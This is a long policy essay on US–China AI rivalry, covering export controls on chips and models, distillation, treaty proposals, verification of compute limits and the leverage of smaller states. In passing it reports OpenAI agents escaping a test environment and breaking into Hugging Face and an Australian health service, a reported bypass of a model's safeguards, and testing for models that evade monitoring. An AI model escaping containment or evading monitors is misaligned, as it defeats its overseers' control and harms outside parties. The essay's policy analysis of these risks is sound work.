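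Having several forums also risks weakening safety rules. Suppose one group of countries offers a state access to AI worth 50 but requires it to test each system before use, which reduces the gain by 10. A rival group offers access worth 45 and requires no tests. The state gains 40 from the first offer and 45 from the second, so it takes the second, unless testing would also prevent more than 5 worth of harm at home. The first group then has to improve its offer or drop the tests. If enough states choose this way, the weakest rules will prevail. The EU warned the Global Dialogue against such a race to the bottom.

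So far, states have not had to choose between forums. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, and in July it signed the WAICO agreement. Kenya belongs to WAICO and was a founding member of the Western-led network of safety institutes. For these governments, the forums are more like useful memberships than rival camps, and joining a second one does not cancel their commitments in the first.

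These forums impose few obligations that a country could escape by choosing another forum. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, WAICO's priorities include no limits on developers, and the UN panel may not prescribe policy. A race to the bottom becomes a serious problem only once one forum adopts rules that burden its members. Influence over technical standards may matter sooner. SESEC asks whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese standards in practice. The latter could easily happen if China supplies the models, the training and the engineers. American suppliers could gain the same influence over Pax Silica's members. The strictness of the rules in many countries would then depend on what their supplier wanted, whichever declarations they had signed.

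## Chips and model access as bargaining tools

The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and for 18 days in 2026 it applied a similar control to AI models. American officials justify these limits mainly on grounds of national security and the need to stay ahead, but some supporters also hope to use them to get a safety agreement with Beijing.

### How controls could help or harm safety

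Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips working together. A country that can't get enough of them develops such models later, so in the meantime it has fewer dangerous systems to lose control of. The leading country gains time for testing, which is why Amodei's plan for slowing down includes chip controls. The leading country can also offer to relax the controls in exchange for concessions.

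However, nothing forces the leader to use its lead for testing. Trump has said that the United States will not slow down, and a company six months ahead may prefer to extend its lead to nine months.

Controls can also make AI less safe. Each new one adds to Beijing's suspicion that safety is a pretext for containment and gives Chinese companies another reason to use Chinese chips, which leaves Washington with less to withhold. Controls can also leave Washington knowing less about who uses AI chips. An American company that wants a licence to sell chips to China has to tell the government who will use them, including Chinese customers who will use them remotely. Washington gets no such information from smugglers or from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips.

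Smuggling is already a problem. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to Gulf News' *Beijing hits back at Washington's chip export restrictions*. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Nvidia chips. American officials had already made that claim about companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

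### The H200 sales

In December 2025 Trump decided, for commercial reasons, to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about 18 months behind the company's best. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that selling China "lagging" chips would take market share from Huawei (Eastland, 2025, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, called such chips "the one thing holding China back in AI" (Asia Financial, *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*).

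The terms followed in January, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. It now considers each application if the seller meets several conditions:

- Shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold to customers in the United States.
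- The sales may not delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance before export.
- The buyer must screen remote users to keep out prohibited parties.

Washington also charges a 25% tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States. None of these terms concerns the safety of the models Chinese companies train on the chips.

By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 chips of this class to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Few of them reached China. In November about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On 17 November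 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips to China but did not explain why.

Bessent attributed the weak sales to "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" as they tried to build their own chips, TechRadar reported. But Chinese companies wanted the chips. CNA found that the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year on the unofficial market, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). Chinese companies had also ordered more than 3 million of the less powerful Nvidia cards that American rules allow. The reluctance came from the Chinese government, which did not want to depend on American technology.

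In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese leaders, for whom "addicted" recalled the Opium Wars, found the remark insulting, and regulators looked for ways to steer companies away from Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*.

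### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this, which took effect three days later. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give a company whose headquarters or parent is in China access to more than a set amount of advanced American computing power. The limit applies to a single centre or to several linked ones, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which products to show a shopper. It also requires licences for many chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that buyers will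 pass the chips on.

The limit is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is very little for training a leading model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size would take 750 H100s about two years at 40% of their top speed.

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is especially exposed because it prefers to rent computing power from overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that, according to people familiar with the company who spoke to Reuters, Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to 12 or longer if it loses overseas computing power entirely. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally come out around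 January 2027, but one of these people thought it might slip to the middle of the year. Moonshot may not lose all its overseas computing power, because operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to obtain licences, which the bureau will consider case by case.

The rule will affect other companies differently. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo says that Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. He expects 2027 to show whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term, but he expects China to become less vulnerable to American restrictions over time. Alibaba says it is already training its next flagship model on its own chips.

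The way Washington introduced the rule may also deepen mistrust, because a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask how long any American assurance about chips would last. The bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

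### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer save computing power by training its model on the answers of a more capable one. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

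Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design. The accusations come from its competitors, and outsiders cannot inspect the records behind them. But a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. That supports the general accusation but doesn't show how much distillation contributed to K3's performance. China makes similar accusations against the United States, according to Expansión's *China busca limitar la exportación de tecnologías de IA* (2026).

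The American companies' defences seem to be working. The Business Times reports that they have slowed Moonshot and helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. Chan thinks the defences will affect Chinese companies sooner than the chip rule. Developers use other models' answers mostly to refine a model they have already built, whereas they need huge amounts of computing power to build a new one.

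Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the American lead may reach up to nine months, compared with a September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Analysts measure the gap in different ways, and one widely used index recently changed its method, so part of the increase may not be real. If it is real, Amodei's companies would have perhaps twice as long to be careful without falling behind, though they would still have to use the time for that purpose.

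### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models without government permission. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer.

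According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. It wrote that applying the directive's standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models.

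The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). OpenAI also limited the release of a new model under pressure from the administration. The government had used an export control to obtain safety commitments in less than three weeks, though from an American company that had to obey the order and had no substitute for the government's permission.

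The restriction applied to allies and rivals alike. McGuire complained in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that Canadians could not use the models, while loopholes still let China obtain the chips used to make them. He thinks export controls are useful for limiting the spread of dangerous technology, but wants them to follow a strategy that other countries can understand.

### Beijing's complaint and its own controls

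On 4 December 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of abusing export controls and creating a "technological iron curtain". China's Commerce Ministry had already promised countermeasures against the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

China had begun preparing its own controls before that rule came out. On 16 October it proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of any model that had at least 2 trillion parameters (adjustable values inside the model), took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranked among the world's top ten. According to ChinaTalk, four Chinese models are above the size threshold and none are above the computing threshold. The proposal would ban exports of the core technology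 of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

The Commerce Ministry gave safety as a reason for the proposal, warning that criminals or terrorists could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, as Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reported. Washington cited a similar danger in June. But the proposal exempts technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for open-source development, so a dangerous open-weight model could still spread worldwide. ChinaTalk also notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to rush out their largest models before the rules become final, which could mean less testing.

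Both governments now describe their technology controls as safety measures, but the controls also keep commercially valuable knowledge at home. A negotiator on either side would struggle to tell which purpose a particular control served.

### The dispute over linkage

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall) that American leverage can produce a safety deal. When he met Communist Party advisers and the heads of AI laboratories in China, they complained about chip controls and then asked to talk about managing risks. He thinks the Geneva talks of 2024 "produced nothing because there was no leverage".

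That explanation is weak, since American chip controls had been in force for more than a year when the Geneva talks took place. Beall would also tighten the controls rather than trade them away, and he would expect Beijing to cooperate on runaway AI and AI weapons because they threaten China too. If that shared danger is enough to secure China's cooperation, the controls may add little.

A direct trade would relax the controls in return for Chinese precautions. Sheehan would refuse this because he expects precautions taken as a favour to be half-hearted. Supporters of a trade can reply that some precautions burden a country more than they benefit it, so someone has to compensate it, and chips are a convenient way to do so.

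Chips and AI safety were only loosely linked at the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed both AI guardrails and H200s, but they signed nothing on guardrails and no H200 had yet reached the approved buyers, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The two subjects have since become more closely linked inside the American government. The Treasury, whose secretary leads the AI talks, helped write the November rule on remote access.

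### How a trade can unravel

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a precaution costs China 30 and reduces the harm it expects to suffer by 15, as in the earlier example of a developer state. China will agree only if it gains at least 15 from something else. The United States would also gain 15 from the precaution. It offers chips worth 25 to China and loses 8 in advantage by selling them.

| | China | United States |
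|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Deal, chips worth 25 to China | +10 | +7 |
| Deal, chips worth 10 to China | −5 | +7 |
| Deal with better chips, worth 20 to China and costing the United States 18 | +5 | −3 |

At first both sides gain. Then Beijing decides that depending on American chips is dangerous in itself and subtracts 15 from their value. Chinese companies still value the chips at 25, but the government, which decides whether to keep the bargain, now values them at 10 and would lose 5 by continuing. Washington could offer better chips, but then Washington would lose from the bargain.

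Something similar happened with the H200. Chinese companies paid high prices for it on the unofficial market while their government kept hundreds of thousands of the chips waiting in Hong Kong. A threat to stop selling H200s would have had little force. Washington also could not guarantee its side of a bargain, because it can license a sale but Nvidia decides whether to ship.

The deal is also fragile while the chips are worth 25 to China. If China quietly took only half the precaution, it would pay 15 and avoid 7.5 in losses, so its gain would rise from 10 to 17.5. The United States would gain 7.5 from the precaution and lose 8 on the chips, a net loss of 0.5. This illustrates Sheehan's objection, and the temptation to cheat is hard to remove because outsiders can rarely see how thoroughly a company has tested its models.

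The November rule could make licensed chips more valuable to Beijing again, since Chinese companies will have fewer to rent. But if Chan is right, that value will shrink as Chinese chips improve. A promise that China keeps only while it needs American chips could lapse within a few years, just as AI models become more capable. If Washington trades chips for safety, it would do better to ask for things that China would still want once it no longer needs the chips, such as a government testing body with trained staff and the authority to examine Chinese companies' models.

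## Binding limits and how they could be checked

A binding limit on AI would be as easy to cheat on as a deal that trades chips for safety precautions, unless rivals could check compliance. The limit has to cover something that matters for safety and that rivals can observe, and it is hard to find anything that meets both conditions.

### What an agreement could restrict

Governments could cap the compute used to train a single model. A very large training run takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so a rival has some chance of noticing it. But compute is only an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is.

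A ban on named capabilities, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, would target the harm directly. However, developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training, when a dangerous model would already exist. A rival would also have to trust the developer's tests or run its own.

Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, so a ban on releasing untested models would be easier to police. But it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment.

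A treaty could also make the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, or the vaguer Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, legally binding. Compliance with either would still be impossible to check, because no government will let a rival's inspectors read the software that supports its nuclear forces.

### Three proposals

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which a group of American forecasters published in July 2026 as a scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation and does not predict that it will happen. Its main clauses are:

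- Both countries declare their AI chips and data centres, and each sends auditors to the other's sites.
- All new training stops for a time, while existing models keep serving customers.
- Training later resumes under a common ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate.
- Companies publish their algorithms but not their trained models, and large companies stop training new open-weight models after 2030.
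- Each country builds new data centres where the other could seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, and destroys its chips there if the deal collapses.

The forecasters rejected a permanent halt because they expect any treaty to break down eventually. They would rather use the time to make AI safe than restart the race in worse conditions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, wants a stricter deal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the figure that most governments use to define frontier models. If inspectors could not verify what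 a group of chips was doing, the owners would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues admit that under the agreement the United States would lose its lead and sensitive information could be exposed.

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank based in India, proposes much less. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the group's proposed regime, which is limited to four "ultimate risks": cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot control. The regime would cover models that were trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations or more and had capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. Developers would test these models for the four dangers before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

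This is the easiest of the three to imagine governments signing, since California, New York and China already require some incident reporting. It would also restrain developers least, because it sets no limit on training. GCSP says nobody disputes the listed risks, yet describes the last one as the most debated. Agreement on the list is also still far from agreement on developers' duties, since Trump's June 2026 order left even testing voluntary.

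### Checking compliance

The test case in War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* is an agreement by the two countries to declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. They would start by declaring their chips and data centres, which is mostly possible now. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so each side could check the other's list against sales records. The biggest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power station produces.

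Plan A estimates that these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Nobody has tested that estimate against a government that was trying to hide chips, and smuggling can make sales records misleading. The missing 1.5% could also matter. If a country had 10 million Nvidia H100 chips, 1.5% would be 150,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks at 40% of their top speed. Plan A calculates that a hidden project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because it would have so little compute compared with everyone else. A full list of chip locations would also show a rival which buildings to attack first in a war.

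Each side would then monitor the declared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of their gates as highly feasible in less than two years. Guards and cameras would record every chip that entered or left, much as inspectors watched missile factories under START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. The monitoring would reveal little except how fast a country was adding chips.

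Inspectors cannot tell from the gates what the chips inside are doing. They could estimate how much computing a site does from its electricity use, but this is difficult where old and new chips run side by side. Tools that could prove a data centre was serving customers and not training a new model are not ready. In July, Astral Codex Ten expected them to take one to two years. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a LessWrong post by a self-described non-expert, similarly concludes that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down. That would cut off the people who already rely on AI, so the tools matter to anyone who wants a pause that governments could sustain.

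Monitoring what the chips compute would also reveal the most about the inspected country. War on the Rocks points out that even summary figures could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computers are and how quickly it could mobilise them in a crisis. A rival could store the data and learn more from it later with better AI. The remedy would be equipment that reports only whether the country is complying and lets it see exactly what it has disclosed. It is not yet known whether such equipment would work against a determined state.

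Inspectors could check the declarations on site without examining every chip. If 1% of the chips in a data centre were running a secret job, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Inspectors can count chips today, but sampling would detect secret training only if they could also tell what each sampled chip was running. Visits would reveal the layout of a site and perhaps any intelligence or military work done on the same machines.

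Records will disagree even when nobody cheats, because chips fail and staff mislabel jobs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that auditors check how AI companies divide their compute, and estimates that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. For a company with a million H100s, 6% would be 60,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in seven weeks.

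False alarms would be common. Suppose that two of 200 data centres are cheating, and that monitoring flags 90% of cheating sites and 5% of honest ones. About 12 sites would be flagged, ten of them honest, and each false alarm could open an honest site to a rival's inspectors. War on the Rocks suggests that a joint technical secretariat handle such cases and that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach. The proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would add a formal mechanism for settling disputes. Neither proposal could force a superpower to comply. The main penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed training too.

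### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

GCSP reports that South Korea uses about 10²⁶ operations as a reference point for high-performance AI, and that a Chinese framework has a special tier near the same figure. The number is easy to write into a treaty, but developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

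| | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 H100 chips at 40% of top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 7.9 years |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 16 months |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 80 days |

A cluster too small to matter today could therefore be big enough in two years. To keep blocking the same capability, negotiators would have to cut the limit by five-sixths every year, which would be difficult given how slow the negotiation of the Lima statement was.

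The sixfold figure is an average based on benchmark scores and may not hold for a particular danger, such as skill at hacking. Even at threefold a year, the capability would take only 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. A hidden project would also need to know the better methods, and Plan A would make them easier to learn by requiring companies to publish their algorithms.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier, but a treaty that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would have missed them. So would the Strategic Foresight Group's regime, which looks at capabilities only in models that have also reached its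 compute range.

IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, an explanation that also flatters the company. At the sixfold annual rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold would be offset in about 15 months.

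Compute limits also tend to assume that developers improve AI mainly through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that companies were turning to other methods, such as giving models more time to reason. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than the model before it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

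In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests tracking pretraining loss instead. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Tracking it would capture gains in pretraining efficiency that a compute limit misses. But Kaplan replied that companies can make a model much more capable after pretraining without changing its loss. The figures for OpenAI's own models illustrate this; the capability scores come from Anthropic's version of a benchmark index.

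| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. This combination is probably better than any single number, but it is much harder to put in a treaty with China, because Anthropic could admit an American auditor far more easily than a Chinese one.

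### What nuclear negotiators could count

Missile silos are large, stay in one place and serve one purpose, so satellites can count them. War on the Rocks contrasts them with the fermenters used in biotechnology, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A big data centre is as easy to spot as a silo, but its purpose is as hard to determine as a fermenter's. A new algorithm can also let a permitted training run produce a model as capable as one from a banned run, so a limit on training can lose its effect in a way that a treaty limit on missiles does not.

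Verifying limits was difficult even for nuclear weapons. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and Moscow feared that inspectors would spy. Both numbers reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate, not a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

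The weaker party also has reason to resist early limits. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control and to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union had no bomb yet and refused. It tested one three years later. China denounced the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty the year before its own first nuclear test. Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their long-range missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers.

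China could see an AI cap in the same way. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Plan A avoids this by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Friedman thinks those concessions are the most likely to make Washington refuse. The forecasters reply that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing. That may be true, but the United States would then be the reluctant party. War on the Rocks adds that a country that expects to keep its lead would not even want to warn its rival about large training runs.

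A freeze at present levels would suit Washington better, while a shared ceiling would suit Beijing better. A deal is possible only if both fear the technology enough, or if neither is confident of winning the race.

### Deterrence through sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Schmidt used to run Google. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed about to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, by physically attacking its data centres. They expect this threat to deter any state from trying. They want governments to spell out the steps of escalation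 in advance and to build data centres far from cities.

The idea has some appeal because it gives the weaker state a way to restrain the leader. But the threat works only if rivals can tell when a project is close to success, as Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A breakthrough might come from a better algorithm, with no new building for a satellite to photograph.

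A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose a rival's breakthrough would do a state 100 units of harm, and an attack would certainly prevent it but carry a 20% risk of a war that does 300 units. Attacking then does 60 units of harm on average, so it makes sense only if the state thinks a breakthrough is more than 60% likely. Intelligence agencies could hardly tell a 50% chance from a 70% one, and overestimating the chance could lead a state to start a needless war.

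The threat of sabotage would also encourage states to hide and fortify their data centres, which would make inspections harder to negotiate. It would make ordinary accidents more dangerous, because a government that expected sabotage would be quick to blame a rival for a failed cooling system or a runaway AI agent.

Plan A's data centres in Canada and Mongolia follow some of the same logic, except that each country would destroy its own chips to keep them from the other. But if the deal collapsed and the chips survived, the race would resume faster than before, because Plan A calls for building many more data centres. Critics call the extra chips "dry tinder". *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* similarly warns that badly managed pauses could use up political support and leave more compute in the world, though it still rates a simple slowdown as probably better than nothing.

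### Waiting for a treaty

The former negotiators in Kimmel's poll were pessimistic even about talks, and a treaty would be even harder to reach. Even in the Plan A scenario, governments do not take the idea seriously until 2028 or 2029. Treaties also break down. Russia suspended New START, the successor to START, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

The opposing worry is that smaller steps will come too late. METR investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says this suggests AI may be less than a year from fully driving its own improvement, but calls that a naive extrapolation. Some key findings in METR's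 report are redacted, so outsiders cannot check how well its conclusion holds up.

Both sides have a point, and the timetable is tight even if everything goes well. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping research on new capabilities at 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They think this is probably not enough and would use the year to prepare something like Plan A. But the shorter estimate for getting the verification tools ready is also a year, and negotiators could not settle the details of inspections until they knew what the tools could do.

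Some advocates now want Washington to act before it has a treaty. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some support, estimating that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely. Limits on American companies' compute would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. These estimates are rough, and they would matter less if Chinese companies found better methods of their own.

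Work on verification makes sense whichever side is right about treaties. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues include it among measures that would have little downside if the danger proved exaggerated, although they are unsure whether slowing AI down would be worthwhile. Without such work, a government that wanted a pause after an accident would have to choose between shutting down its data centres and trusting its rival.

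In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can confirm either the original date or the new one. Independent auditors could practise by checking the next such delay against the company's chip logs, with its cooperation and without foreign inspectors. This would be far easier than verifying a treaty with China, and a failure would show which tools still needed work.

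## What countries without leading AI companies can do

A treaty on frontier AI might give most countries no say in how it worked. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of the governing council. The drafters expect to add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Countries without a leading AI company therefore need to know what leverage they have. They already bear some of the risk. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into an Australian government health service, and Australia had no authority over the test the model came from.

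### Six sources of influence

| Source of influence | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | Developers and larger governments want something the country does well | They can stop wanting it, or find it elsewhere |
| Convening | A host chooses the subject and gets companies to make public promises | Nobody enforces the promises |
| Market access | Companies must follow local rules to sell there | They can release a product late, or stay away |
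| Supply-chain position | The country licenses goods that AI developers need | Larger powers can retaliate |
| Votes | Small states count as much as large ones in many UN and standards bodies | Winning a vote doesn't bind a superpower |
| Joint action | Several countries make the same demand | One large member can leave |

Most countries can convene talks on AI safety. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth, which is a fair complaint because France cannot check a shutdown mechanism inside an American laboratory.

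A supply-chain position can be much more powerful. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could in theory slow every frontier developer. But the machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a say over their sale. Britain has no such chokepoint. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) suggests that Britain's scientific AI models and young hardware companies could give it something to offer the United States and China in return for access to their AI. The paper also notes that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in the United States, and that some British data centre projects face a 15-year wait for a grid connection.

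Votes matter most in setting technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization gives each national standards body one vote. Its standards are voluntary, but laws and purchasing contracts often refer to them, so engineers from a small country who help write a testing standard can affect companies that no treaty covers.

### How Britain gained access to unreleased models

The AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model. Developers provide models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute won their cooperation largely because it had money and skilled staff before other governments did. Narayan put its technical staff at over a hundred in October 2026, and Associated Press figures for the American testing centre imply a British budget of about $80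 million a year.

In return, companies get skilled testers who look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before customers or criminals find them. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a company could not easily obtain. Ministers and buyers also give more weight to a public body's findings than to a company's own assurances.

Britain gets early warning of AI risks through its AI Security Institute. Cavanaugh and Singer write that early access to Anthropic's Mythos models let the institute look for vulnerabilities before the models reached the country's critical infrastructure. They add that an industry that checks AI systems for customers has grown up around the institute and employs more than 12,500 people.

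### What could end the access

Britain's access proved fragile in September 2026. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, the first time it had left the British out of pre-release testing. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models until the US government had tested them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" and that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners.

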